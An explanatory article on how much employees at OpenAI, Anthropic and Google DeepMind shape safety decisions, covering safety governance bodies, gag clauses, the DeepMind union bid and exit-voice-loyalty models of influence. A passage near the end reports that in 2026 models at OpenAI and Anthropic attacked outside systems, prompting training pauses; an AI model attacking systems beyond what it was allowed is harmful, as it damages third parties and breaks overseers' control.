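# Measuring how much influence employees have over safety decisions at AI companies

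## Who makes safety decisions at AI companies, and what say employees have

Employee influence over AI safety is how much the views of staff change the way an AI company trains, tests and releases its systems. The subject mostly concerns the few companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their employees often learn about a dangerous capability or a shortened test before outsiders do, and for some years they have argued with their employers about such issues, sometimes in public. People disagree about how much these arguments change. The companies rarely publish how they reached a decision and employees seldom get a vote, so outsiders have to infer employees' influence from what becomes public.

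### Terms

A *safety decision* is a company's choice about training, testing, releasing, restricting or pausing an AI system, or about the resources and rules for doing so safely. *Influence* is the difference between what leadership decided and what it would have decided without employees' views. If leadership would have made the same decision anyway, employees had no influence, even if many of them objected. Influence can also make a decision less cautious, for example when employees push to release a product sooner.

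*Leverage* is what leadership could lose if employees left, refused work or spoke out. It is a source of influence, but people often confuse it with influence itself.

An unhappy member of an organisation can leave or try to change its decisions by objecting, inside the organisation or outside it. The economist Albert Hirschman called these *exit* and *voice*, which are now the standard terms. *Formal voice* is a say guaranteed by law, contract or company rules, such as a union agreement, a works council (an elected staff body that management must consult) or board seats for staff. An engineer who talks her manager out of a bad idea has used voice, but she has no formal voice if the manager doesn't have to listen to her.

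Google DeepMind in 2026 shows why employees' leverage should be distinguished from their influence. *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026) reports interviews with union supporters from the London office, who said that the company could not easily replace its researchers. Sofia Liguori, a researcher who had resigned over military contracts, added that it could not withstand a strike. These are organisers' claims about their own strength, but even if they are right, that strength did not stop Google from agreeing in April 2026 to let the US Department of Defense use its models for classified work, a move that more than 600 employees opposed, according to Computer Weekly's *Google AI workers vote to unionise over IDF and US military tech*. Such a contract is a safety decision in so far as it settles who may use a model and for what. The employees' opposition may have softened the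 deal's terms, but showing that they had influence would require evidence that the deal would have been different had nobody objected, which evidence about how hard they are to replace cannot provide.

### The decisions at stake

Staff and leadership can disagree about safety at several points in the life of a model. Some of the examples below come from a collection of OpenAI cases that Obsolete, a newsletter on the AI industry, published in April 2025.

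- Whether to start a training run, or to pause one. A model can pose risks before any customer touches it, because the company's own staff use it first.
- How long to test. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. A company spokesperson suggested that this was not a fair description.
- Whether to release, when, and to whom. OpenAI put out GPT-4.1 without a safety report, on the ground that it was not a frontier model.
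- How much computing power safety researchers get. According to Fortune, OpenAI's Superalignment team, whose task was to work out how to build smarter-than-human AI safely, never received the computing power that the company had promised it.
- What the company's own safety policy requires. When OpenAI revised its policy in April 2025, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher there, pointed out that it had dropped a promise to test models fine-tuned for risky fields such as bioengineering.
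- What outside evaluators may see. Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists the UK AI Security Institute among the bodies that had early access to its Gemini 3 model. At OpenAI the extent of such access was still a live issue in the autumn of 2026.

Some of these choices are more visible to the public than others, so the record of disputes probably overrepresents those about releases and published policies. Hardly anyone outside a company can see how much computing power its safety team asked for and did not get.

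### Who formally decides

At OpenAI, the body closest to the work is the Safety Advisory Group, a committee of employees. A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that the company had consolidated all safety governance under the group, whose chair serves a one-year term. Sandhini Agarwal, the first chair under this arrangement, was responsible for deciding which safeguards a model needed. The group has an advisory role under the Preparedness Framework, the safety policy OpenAI published in April 2025. The chief executive or someone he designates makes the final decision on a release, and the board can reverse it.

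OpenAI created the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of its board, in May 2024 to make recommendations to the full board. Chief executive Sam Altman was one of its members. By September of that year, Altman had left the committee and Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, had become its chair. The committee's powers later grew. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California provided that the committee could halt a release.

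Both bodies still existed in October 2026. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, whom OpenAI had dismissed from its safety and alignment staff a week earlier, addressed both bodies and a third, the Mission Advisory Council, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They wrote that these bodies "hold oversight responsibility for safety". Their statement is good evidence that the bodies exist, but not of what each can block. Even a former employee told Obsolete that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety or who was working on it.

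Anthropic has an unusual body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board but does not approve individual models. As the company described it in 2023, the trustees have no financial stake in Anthropic and may elect a share of its directors that grows over time to a majority. Staff do not elect the trustees, who choose their own successors. Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy as of 2025, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer judged whether a model's safeguards were sufficient, and the board approved changes to the policy after consulting the Trust. The policy gave staff a modest formal voice, allowing them to report breaches anonymously but giving them no right to make safety decisions. The policy's details change between versions, so those from 2025 may no longer hold.

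Google DeepMind has the most safety bodies and the least clarity about which of them makes the final decision. Its Launch Review forum approves model releases, according to Google. An AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and directors of Google's parent company Alphabet, advises on the long-term risks and benefits of artificial general intelligence. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* page (March 2026 version) also lists a Responsibility and Safety Council, led by two senior executives, which reviews projects against Google's AI Principles, and an AGI Safety Council led by co-founder Shane Legg. Koray Kavukcuoglu has run the laboratory day to day since August 2026 and reports to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Demis Hassabis, the former chief executive, became chairman.

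Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (version 3.1, April 2026) sets thresholds of dangerous capability, for instance in cyberattacks or in automating AI research. When a model reaches one, the company may release it only after an "appropriate governance function" has found the remaining risk acceptable. For thresholds that concern automated research and loss of human control, the same rule applies to high-risk uses inside Google. The framework doesn't identify this function. Its section on governance is a single paragraph stating that the company has clearly allocated responsibilities at all levels. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, calls the section "thin", which seems fair.

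The framework also has a gap, because its test of whether safeguards have made the risk acceptable applies to deployment but not to further development. To keep developing a model past a threshold, the company needs only to judge that it has protected the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system) well enough against theft. If an employee thinks that training itself has become too dangerous, the framework does not require anyone to sign off on continuing.

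Some employees do have real influence over safety decisions. A member of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group probably shapes more of them than anyone who signs a letter. But these employees are appointed, and leadership can reassign them. In July 2024, OpenAI removed Aleksander Mądry as head of Preparedness, its team for catastrophic risks, without a public announcement. A former senior employee told Obsolete that Mądry had at one point been the only person in a safety role at OpenAI with any power.

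### Why formal voice is weak

Most people at OpenAI and Anthropic work in California, where employment is by default *at will*, which means the employer may end it at any time without giving a reason, as long as the real reason is not illegal. *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, by the legal research institute LawAI, sets out the main exceptions. State courts generally bar dismissals that violate a clearly established public policy, and California protects employees who report violations of law. Neither exception does much to protect ordinary disagreement, because an employee who thinks a model needs another month of testing, for example, is usually not reporting a violation of law. DeepMind's staff in London are somewhat safer, because British law requires a fair reason for dismissal once an employee has served a qualifying period.

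Pay adds to the pressure because AI companies give much of it in shares or similar rights that *vest*, or become the employee's own, in instalments over several years. Employees who resign or lose their jobs normally forfeit whatever has not yet vested. They therefore risk more money in a dispute with leadership when their vesting schedule has longer to run and the company's valuation is higher.

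OpenAI once went further and put vested shares at risk. According to LawAI, it made departing employees choose between giving up this equity, which they had already earned, and signing an agreement never to criticise the company, even on the basis of public facts. OpenAI apologised when this came out in 2024 and promised to drop the terms. The law that had allowed them changed little, since American courts give wide scope to freedom of contract.

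Some of DeepMind's British contracts also contain a lifelong ban on criticism. In the autumn of 2026, after two researchers resigned and made the clause public, Google removed the part that outlasts employment from contracts for new hires. It also told staff it would not enforce the clause against people who leave, but it did not change existing contracts, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag*, which draws on the Washington Post. One employee doubted a court would uphold the ban but thought it would still frighten colleagues into silence.

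None of the bodies described above has a seat for a representative elected by employees, and the three companies' published arrangements include no works council. American and British law do not require companies to give employees board seats, whereas German law requires this of large firms. Union membership is also low in computer and mathematical occupations, at 3.7% compared with 10% elsewhere, according to official US figures cited by Steinhorn.

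### The union bid at Google DeepMind

In May 2026, members of the Communication Workers Union at DeepMind's London office voted by 98% to seek recognition, which would oblige Google to bargain with the union. Only union members took part, so the figure does not measure opinion across the office. The organisers aimed to make DeepMind the first frontier laboratory to unionise. According to Computer Weekly, their demands include an independent ethics oversight body, a restored pledge not to build AI for weapons or surveillance, and a right for individuals to refuse projects on moral grounds.

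A spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that Google had no recognised union at DeepMind or in its wider British business. Google declined to recognise one voluntarily and offered talks through Acas, Britain's public conciliation service. After the talks failed to settle the matter, the Communication Workers Union and a second union, Unite, applied on 12 November to the Central Arbitration Committee, the government body that handles such disputes. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays a report by WIRED, the unions asked the committee to confirm that there was enough support for a ballot, whose result would legally bind Google. A union official complained that management had treated the earlier meetings as a box-ticking exercise. Google replied that it had acted in good faith and had listened to staff who want a union and staff who do not.

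On 1 December Steinhorn said the vote was coming soon, but gave no date and mentioned no ruling by the committee. She said the unions would represent 1,200 staff, up from about 1,000 in earlier reports. At that point the unions had applied for recognition but had not received it. *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters* (Stan, 2026) reported in November that Google would let a third union, Prospect, recruit on its premises under a new law on workplace access. This would allow Prospect to sign up members but would not give it the right to bargain.

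Even if the unions win the ballot, staff might not gain a say over safety decisions. The unions' formal request covered pay, hours and holidays, and LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise* noted an understanding that business strategy and corporate governance fall outside collective bargaining. Employees interviewed by Steinhorn say DeepMind now takes a similar position, that staff may negotiate over holiday pay and hours but not over which contracts or technologies they work on. The organisers still want the agreement to include a right of refusal, which Google could grant but the British procedure would not require. Recognition would more likely add to staff's leverage first, by giving them an organisation that can call a strike. They would have to win any formal say over releases or military uses in later bargaining.

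### Four public signals

Employees have most of their say outside formal channels, so outsiders look to four kinds of event. The first is resignation, which some employees publicly explain. In an open letter, staff make a demand or give a warning, and some may sign anonymously. An internal dispute is a disagreement between staff and leadership that outsiders learn about through leaks, court testimony or later accounts. In whistleblowing, an employee reports suspected wrongdoing or danger to someone who might act on it, such as a regulator, a board member or a journalist.

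## Four views of how much influence employees have

People who follow these events have drawn four conclusions. Some think staff have a lot of influence because companies are afraid of losing them. Others, many of them inside the companies, think staff influence decisions mostly through ordinary discussion and that public conflict is the exception. Many former employees think staff are overruled whenever safety is expensive. A fourth group thinks the question can't be settled from the public record. These views can overlap, since a company might grant its researchers' cheap requests and refuse their expensive ones.

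### Companies fear losing scarce talent

In a podcast episode that the careers charity 80,000 Hours (2026) published as text on 3 November, Rob Wiblin argued that public pressure on AI companies had achieved a remarkable amount for modest effort. He reasoned that many people at the companies want to do the right thing, and that the companies are "scared their staff are going to conclude that they're the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent. A scandal can therefore influence an executive who feels no shame, provided he thinks his researchers do, even if nobody resigns. Wiblin expects such pressure to matter more as AI development speeds up, because legislation will often come too late.

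One of Wiblin's examples is a draft federal law that Anthropic had been circulating privately. Under the draft, the federal government could halt the training of a model only if the Commerce Secretary convinced a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and any stop order would lapse after 45 days. The draft would also have overridden several state AI laws. After fierce criticism online, Anthropic said it would rewrite the language on state powers, though by Wiblin's reading states would still have no power to halt training. He urged Anthropic's employees to keep up the pressure, because he thought the policy team would probably see reason. It is hard to tell whose criticism made the company retreat. Wiblin treats staff, journalists and outside experts as parts of one effort, so his track record doesn't show what staff achieved on their own.

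Haydn Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, had developed the argument from scarcity six years earlier. He opened with a 2019 remark by Demis Hassabis, then DeepMind's chief executive, that there "aren't enough researchers to go around", so individual researchers have a lot of power. Belfield treated bargaining power as the ability to impose costs on the other side for failing to agree, while avoiding or absorbing one's own. He then applied five factors that labour scholars use to predict when workers win. Four favoured AI employees: their companies' products needed constant upkeep and depended on public goodwill, replacements were hard to find, demand for researchers exceeded supply, and many researchers seemed willing to act together or leave. In a small British survey he cited, 16% of people working in AI had left a company over products they thought harmful, compared with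 5% of all tech workers. The fifth factor, the structure of bargaining, counted against AI employees because few belonged to unions and confidentiality agreements kept many quiet.

Belfield's main success story was Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google decided in June 2018 not to renew, two months after 3,000 employees signed a letter against it. He suggested that on military AI, employees might be *veto players*, a political science term for people who must agree to any change. Management and the government might both want the work but be unable to do it without researchers. In April 2026, Google made a classified military deal despite staff opposition, which suggests that any such veto did not last.

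Astral Codex Ten's *AI Company Employees Should Unionize*, a blog post from late 2026, makes the strongest claim for employee influence. It argues that if a dozen top researchers threatened to walk out, the company would want to negotiate even if the law didn't require it to. American law protects two or more employees who act together over working conditions, even without a recognised union. Employees who strike over a pure safety issue lose that protection, but the post argues that a company would be unlikely to fire dozens of people who are each worth tens of millions of dollars. Staff at rival companies could also coordinate. If researchers at OpenAI refused to build a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor, researchers at Anthropic could refuse too, so neither company would have to fear that the other would build it first.

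These arguments are much stronger evidence of what staff could do than of what they will do. The dozen researchers have to want the same thing enough to risk their jobs. In November 2023 nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to quit unless Sam Altman, whom the board had dismissed, came back. Staff had plenty of leverage that week, but most of them did not use it to push for caution. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes the threat as a choice for a more conventional, commercial company, in which their equity would be worth millions.

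The supporting cases also come from a skewed sample. Boag, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Tech Worker Organizing for Power and Accountability*, characterised 150 documented collective actions by tech workers and explored several successful campaigns in detail. Their study is useful for planning a campaign, but it cannot show how often campaigns succeed. AI researchers may also not stay scarce. Belfield worried about a growing supply of graduates, and *AI Company Employees Should Unionize* warns that AI systems could start making researchers obsolete as soon as 2027.

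### Ordinary debate does most of the work

OpenAI's leaders say disagreement is routine at the company. On 9 October 2026, after the dismissal of three safety researchers drew criticism, its research leaders published a statement that Financial Express reproduced. "Safety and research debates happen every day at OpenAI, often spirited and highly critical," they wrote. They called these debates essential to making the right decisions and denied that the company had ever dismissed anyone for raising concerns. In June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of AI companies published a letter asking for protection from retaliation, OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", according to Engadget's *AI workers demand stronger whistleblower protections in open letter*.

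A good argument for this position is that outsiders tend to underestimate how often staff get their way, because they mostly see the disagreements that people inside failed to settle. When a researcher persuades a manager to add a test, the public rarely hears about it. Staff also have influence without persuading anyone, because the people who build a system make many of the choices themselves. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin that company safety teams are probably the biggest force for making AI systems safe at a technical level. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) reports interviews with 40 developers who had some authority to intervene in their systems on ethical grounds, though how much varied. They often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making.

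At Anthropic, the evidence comes more from what current employees feel free to say, and it suggests that they get a hearing. When the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026 with a public warning, two senior colleagues backed parts of it under their own names (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the company, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that employees' concern increases with seniority. In a staff group chat, someone remarked that Coxon had only said "what we've all been saying", according to The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026).

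Employees can be heard without changing any decisions. OpenAI wrote its statement to defend a contested dismissal, and the statement identifies no decision that internal debate changed. Anthropic's openness does not show influence either. Coxon's complaint was that his colleagues there understood the danger well and were "locked in a race to get there first" anyway. If leadership and staff agree about the risk and the company carries on, free discussion has changed little.

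### Staff lose when safety is costly

Many departed researchers have said something similar. William Saunders told a US Senate committee in 2024 that he had resigned from OpenAI because he no longer trusted the company to make responsible decisions about artificial general intelligence on its own, according to Understanding AI's *How a single tweet transformed the AI safety debate*. Jan Leike, who had led OpenAI's Superalignment team, complained that "shiny products" took priority over safety. Mrinank Sharma, who headed Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, left in February 2026 and wrote in his farewell letter that he had "repeatedly seen how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", as quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).

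Zoë Hitzig, who left OpenAI the same week, described more specifically how commercial incentives might do this. According to Scripps News' *AI safety shake-up*, she argued that building an advertising business on ChatGPT would give OpenAI a reason to maximise engagement and to shape users' behaviour in ways nobody yet understands. Her argument doesn't depend on anyone being insincere, since a company can mean its principles when it writes them and later find that they cost too much money to keep.

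Platformer describes a common pattern inside technology companies. Management hires idealistic people to build safeguards and backs them for a while, then loses enthusiasm as commercial pressure grows. Some of these employees speak out. The company then dissolves the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. According to Platformer, versions of this happened at Meta and Google before OpenAI.

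Competition makes the problem worse, because even a leader who agrees with staff may feel unable to act alone. Yoshua Bengio, an outsider to the companies whose research helped create modern AI, made this argument in *Bengio: ‘If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies’* (2026). He wrote that safety work at the companies is not slowing the race enough and sometimes conflicts with the aim of making the next model easier to ship.

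Several former employees also counter OpenAI's picture of constant debate with the complaint that leaders listened attentively, promised change and then did not act. Huxiu's *为什么顶尖的AI研究员，开始纷纷叛逃自己所在的公司？* (2026) reports this complaint in a Chinese account of New York Magazine's interviews with eight people who had left OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the eight left instead because they thought they could do better research on unemployment and social change elsewhere.

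The most systematic evidence comes from ordinary software engineers. In *It's about power*, Widder, Zhen and colleagues (2023) asked engineers whether they had ever had ethical concerns about a system they were working on, what they did and how it turned out. They received 115 survey responses over 87 days in 2022, then interviewed 21 of the respondents. The survey did not define "ethical", so the concerns ranged from software bugs to the existence of the arms industry.

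The outcome of raising a concern depended largely on how much of the business it called into question. One engineer found an error in a safety simulation for construction cranes, which prompted a large investigation because accidents had already made everyone nervous. Another wanted an app to stop tracking workers once they left a building site. His manager agreed that the tracking was a problem but rejected the fix as too much work. A third engineer warned that rounding off map coordinates would wrongly deny people insurance, and his manager threatened to fire him. An employee of a payday lender objected to payday lending itself and saw no point in speaking up.

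Engineers did sometimes win larger arguments, often by putting them in commercial terms. A machine-learning researcher who worried about surveillance steered his project away from identifying faces by pointing out that the team was too small for it. Ultimatums had mixed results. When an engineer refused to work on a rushed update to hospital software, management reconsidered the update. A company might replace someone who resigned and continue the project, but two interviewees thought or had heard that their departure had ended the project. So people who were hard to replace did have leverage in these cases, much as Belfield would predict. Many others could not risk testing their leverage because they had families to support or visas that depended on their jobs.

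In May 2022, David Gray Widder told engineers in *Ethical AI isn't just how you build it* (Widder, 2022) that they could "vote with our feet" and find other work with little or no gap in employment or loss of pay. Many of the engineers who answered his team's survey that summer felt less free to leave than this suggests. In the later study, his team also criticises Belfield for treating the AI community as a single body with the power of its most privileged members. None of the interviewees who worked on AI thought of themselves as organised.

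It is unclear how far these findings apply to OpenAI or Anthropic. The participants volunteered because they had concerns, so the study cannot show how often engineers get their way. Only one interviewee worked at a large technology company at the time, and he described no concerns there. Most of the others were contractors or worked for smaller or non-technology firms. A frontier researcher with millions in savings has less to fear from a manager. The same caution applies to IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026), which reports a 2024 survey of 421 developers. More than half regretted the social impact of something they had worked on at their current company, and most said they would go along with questionable work.

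The testimony of departed researchers has a selection problem too, since people who won their arguments had less reason to leave. But the harder problem is deciding what counts as "costly". In 2026 both OpenAI and Anthropic took steps to pause training after their models had attacked outside systems, and pausing is costly in a race. Continuing may have been even more costly by then, but if every safety measure a company accepts is judged not costly after the fact, no evidence could count against the claim. A fair test would require someone to estimate how costly a measure would be before leadership decides.

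### The public record cannot settle it

Few people defend this view, but it follows from problems that many people describe. The 2024 letter on retaliation is an example. Platformer found only one specific complaint in the New York Times report on the letter, which was that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied this. The signatories may have had little to report, or their confidentiality agreements may have stopped them from reporting more. Platformer expected readers to see in the letter whatever they already believed about AI safety.

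Successful influence can be even harder to see. Leadership may drop a plan because it expects staff to object, which leaves no objection to record. Political scientists call this an *anticipated reaction*. Formal models of bargaining predict that the strongest threats will often leave no recorded objection either. Most explicit attempts at influence also happen in private. In September 2026, six anonymous employees told reporters that AI workers were urging top executives to pause development. The same report describes researchers meeting in encrypted chats and at private dinners. Without these sources, outsiders would have had only the public posts to go on, and they still know little about how the executives replied.

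Failures are also hard to see from outside a company. Mikita Balesni, one of the three researchers OpenAI dismissed, had been working inside the company to keep its models' reasoning open to monitoring, with support from board members and executives, according to the researchers' letter. The public learned of this from the dispute over his dismissal. Even the record of departures is incomplete. Alberto, in *The Singularity Paradox*, points out that the press covers researchers who move from one AI company to another and tends to miss those who leave the industry for good.

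All this is a strong reason to distrust any estimate of how often staff succeed, but a weaker reason to give up on individual cases, where leaked messages or sworn testimony can sometimes show what leadership intended before employees objected. Scepticism can also be too easy on the companies, which hold most of the missing evidence. If outsiders treat influence as unknowable, a company can keep its deliberations secret and never have to show that its staff affect decisions.

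### Where the views part

**What a departure means.** People who think employees have leverage see a resignation as a loss to the company and a warning that more may follow, while those who think staff lose the important arguments see it as proof that objecting failed. OpenAI's leaders could fairly answer that one researcher's exit is weak evidence about the thousands of colleagues who stayed. People also disagree about whether to leave, since a person who resigns can use their leverage only once. Bengio urges researchers who put safety first to leave, although he grants that insiders have far more information and resources. Pamela Mishkin, a former OpenAI employee who announced a group called the Coalition of Concerned AI Staff, encouraged those who remain to ask "how to use your leverage in staying".

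It is unclear whether employees caused the concessions that followed their demands. In the week Coxon resigned, employees pressed executives for a pause, Altman told his staff that OpenAI was willing to slow down alongside its rivals, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for slower progress. The timing suggests that employees had some influence, but there were other pressures too. The attack on Hugging Face in July had already alarmed the industry, politicians were calling for investigations, and Understanding AI counted more than 170 million views of Coxon's post. At 3,800 words, Amodei's essay may well have been under way before Coxon wrote anything. Nolan attributes the companies' earlier steps to pause training partly to a July letter from more than 1,300 employees, but cites no document or executive to show that the letter made the difference. The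 pause was short, since OpenAI began training a more powerful model on 28 August.

**How far fear silences objections.** The three dismissed researchers wrote that their former colleagues had become afraid to speak, a *chilling effect* that would hide dissent from both management and the public. OpenAI says it encourages dissent. Employees can also stay silent for other reasons. Connor Leahy of ControlAI, which lobbies for AI regulation, said that people had long kept quiet because they feared seeming too alarmist, which is as much a fear of other people's opinions as of the employer. Some of Widder's respondents found it harder to object when the boss was friendly. Some employees also disagree with what they are being asked to support. In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Safety researchers should take public stance*, someone who appears to work at an AI company declined to campaign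 for a ban on superintelligent AI because he thought it politically unrealistic.

**Measuring influence without inside access.** Wiblin bases his view on seeing companies back down, and the departed researchers base theirs on seeing safety lose out. A sceptic would want to know what leadership had planned before staff objected, and that information is usually in internal messages, meeting notes and drafts. OpenAI has the most to gain from opening such records if its account of daily debate is right. It could publish a few past release decisions with the objections staff raised and the changes that followed. Its October statement instead called individual employment matters private and said a public back-and-forth would not be productive.

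## Why the same signal can mean strong or weak influence

Political scientists also have to infer citizens' influence over governments from visible behaviour. In one of their simple models, people with a lot of influence and people with none can behave the same way.

### Exit, voice and loyalty

In *Exit, Voice and Loyalty*, Hirschman (1970) asked what makes people leave (exit) or complain (voice) when a firm, organisation or country they belong to gets worse. He described loyalty as an attachment that makes people more likely to stay and argue when they might otherwise have quit. Exit can also undermine voice. In his examples of Nigerian railways and public schools, departures removed the people who cared most about quality and would have complained most effectively, without forcing an improvement.

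Hirschman thought of decline as an accident that managers would want to fix if they knew about it. Some safety problems are like this, including the crane-simulation error in the study by Widder and colleagues. But when leaders release a model over their safety team's objections, they already know what the team thinks.

*An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics* (Clark, Golder and Golder, 2017) describes deliberate decisions of this sort as a game between a government and a citizen. The same logic applies to an employer and its staff. The game starts after the government has taken something worth 1 from the citizen, for example by raising a tax.

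1. The citizen leaves, speaks up or carries on as before. Leaving gives her E, the value of her best alternative, and carrying on gives her 0. Clark, Golder and Golder call carrying on "loyalty", though a loyal citizen in their sense may simply have nowhere to go.
2. If she speaks up, she pays a cost, c. The government then either gives back what it took or ignores her.
3. If the government ignores her, she either leaves or stays.

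The government keeps the 1 unless it gives way. It also receives L, the value of a loyal citizen, whenever she stays.

The game is solved by working backwards from the last step. A citizen the government has ignored will leave only if E is greater than 0. If she would stay anyway, the government has no reason to give anything back. If she would leave, it gives way only if the L it would lose is greater than the 1 it would keep. Voice therefore works only when the citizen can credibly threaten to leave and the government needs her to stay. An engineer with three job offers has no influence through this route if her company would be happy to see her go. Speaking up must also be worth the trouble. If E is greater than 1 − c, the citizen does better by leaving at once, even when the government would have given way.

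In an extended version of the game, the government first decides whether to take anything. If it needs the citizen and knows she would leave if it took something, it takes nothing, so she never has to speak. Clark, Golder and Golder conclude that the most powerful people are the least likely to use their voice.

### A worked example

Suppose an AI company is considering an early release that some of its employees oppose. In this invented example, leadership gains 10 by going ahead, gets 0 by dropping the plan, and loses L if the objectors leave. If the release goes ahead, objectors get 1 by staying and E by leaving, so they leave only if E is greater than 1. Both sides know all the numbers.

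| E (objectors' gain from leaving) | L (leadership's loss if they leave) | What happens | What outsiders see | Objectors' influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 15 | Leadership drops the plan in advance | No dispute | Strong |
| 2 | 5 | Leadership goes ahead and objectors leave | Resignations | None |
| 0 | 15 | Leadership goes ahead and objectors stay silent | No dispute | None |
| 0 | 5 | Leadership goes ahead and objectors stay silent | No dispute | None |

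When E is 2 and L is 15, going ahead would leave the company with 10 − 15 = −5, so leadership drops the plan before anyone objects. When E is 2 but L is only 5, leadership goes ahead because the company still gains 5 after the objectors leave. When E is 0 and L is 15, the objectors are as hard to replace as in the first case, but they would lose too much by leaving, perhaps unvested shares or a visa. Leadership knows this and goes ahead.

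Outsiders can't reliably tell these cases apart by checking whether the company released the model. Companies rarely announce the plans they abandon, and a release that staff silently resented looks like one that nobody minded. Turnover figures would mislead too, because in this example people resign only where they had no influence.

The example may also explain why some observers think employees have leverage while others think they lose whenever safety is expensive. Objectors whose departure would cost the company 15 can stop a plan worth 10, but not one worth 20. The same people could therefore win many disputes over less valuable plans and still lose when a plan is worth more to the company. Google's staff may have been as hard to replace in 2026 as in 2018, when the company gave up Project Maven, and may have lost in 2026 because military work had become more valuable to the company.

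### Anticipated reactions and control of the agenda

The political scientist Carl Friedrich described this hidden form of influence in the 1930s and called it the rule of anticipated reactions. Bachrach and Baratz (1963), in *Decisions and Nondecisions*, illustrated it with a president who sends Congress only bills that a majority is likely to accept. Congress passes all of them, but this does not show that the president has power over Congress, since he tailored them to its wishes.

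Friedrich gave the example of Sir Eyre Crowe, a British official who said that public opinion had only once forced the Foreign Office to change its policy. Friedrich replied that officials there considered almost daily how the public and Parliament would react, and avoided reversing course by guessing those reactions correctly. The leaders of an AI company could likewise say truthfully that staff had never made them withdraw a release, even if they considered how staff would react before every release.

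Friedrich also argued that if a group has visibly forced one reversal, it has probably influenced other decisions too. By this reasoning, Google's withdrawal from Project Maven is some evidence that it avoided similar contracts in the following years because it expected employees to object. But the rule can't be used to estimate how long the effect lasts.

*Two Faces of Power* (Bachrach and Baratz, 1962) argued that people can exercise power without winning any open dispute, by maintaining values and procedures that keep an issue from coming up. When they do this well, there is no decision for a researcher to study. Robert Dahl's research on who governed New Haven had concluded that a citizens' commission was virtually powerless because it neither initiated nor vetoed any of the mayor's proposals. Bachrach and Baratz replied that the commission might just as plausibly have been so powerful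 that the mayor never proposed anything it would dislike.

At AI companies, leadership probably has more of this control over the agenda than staff do. In the union talks at Google DeepMind, for example, the company is not prepared to negotiate business strategy. A list of the resulting agreements might show staff winning concessions on holidays and never losing an argument about military contracts, because nobody had bargained over the contracts.

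A later critique, *Nondecisions and Power* (1975), argued that Bachrach and Baratz's approach does not help empirical research. This criticism is fair, since researchers who treat silence as a sign of power could find power anywhere. Dahl had already insisted that a claim of hidden domination could be confirmed only by examining a series of concrete decisions. A claim that a quiet company is secretly deferring to its staff likewise needs separate evidence, such as a draft plan that leadership dropped because of its staff.

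### When people misjudge each other

Nobody protests in the worked example, because everyone can foresee the result. Objectors who would win don't need to protest, and for the rest it would be wasted effort. Real protests happen partly because people misjudge the result in advance.

Suppose L is 15 and leadership thinks E is equally likely to be 2 or 0. If it went ahead regardless of what staff did, it would expect to gain 10 − 0.5 × 15 = 2.5. This is better than nothing, so it announces the release. Suppose also that objectors get 4 if leadership backs down. A public protest reduces their payoff by 1 if they could easily leave, but by 4 if they couldn't, because they have more to fear from retaliation.

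Objectors who could easily leave get 2 by resigning and 4 − 1 = 3 by protesting successfully, so they protest. Objectors who are stuck get 1 by keeping quiet and at most 4 − 4 = 0 by protesting, so they keep quiet. Leadership can infer from this that the protesters would leave, so it withdraws the plan. These employees are exactly as strong as the ones who stopped the release without saying anything, and they had to protest only because leadership didn't know how strong they were.

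A protest that reduced everyone's payoff by only 1 would be less convincing, because employees who could never leave would be tempted to join in and leadership could no longer tell who was serious. Clark, Golder and Golder show that a government that can't tell may give way to everyone if it thinks a real threat is likely enough. With the numbers above, leadership would have to believe that the chance that E is 2 is higher than two-thirds. Weak employees can therefore benefit from leadership's uncertainty, as long as they don't reveal that they would stay. They might lose that advantage if they threatened to walk out and then didn't.

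Leadership can also overestimate how much leverage employees have. Bachrach and Baratz describe people who comply with what they think someone else wants, even though that person never intended to punish them for refusing. An executive might cancel a release for fear of a walkout that was never going to happen. The employees would then have influenced the decision without having much leverage.

Staff also misjudge leadership. Those who wrongly believe the company can't do without them may protest and be ignored. Clark, Golder and Golder suspect much everyday protest comes from mistakes like this. Employees who underestimate their value may resign without saying anything, even though leadership would have listened.

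In the basic game, where both sides know the payoffs, a person who leaves or protests must have had a good enough alternative to staying. Her choice to leave doesn't show whether leadership needed her. Silence doesn't show this either, as Clark, Golder and Golder illustrate with East Germany. Most East Germans put up with their communist government, and most observers thought it was stable and did not depend much on its citizens. Then Hungary opened its border with Austria in May 1989, which gave East Germans a way out. They began to protest in Leipzig and East Berlin, and the government eventually opened the Berlin Wall. It had depended on its citizens all along, but this was hard to see while they were unable to leave.

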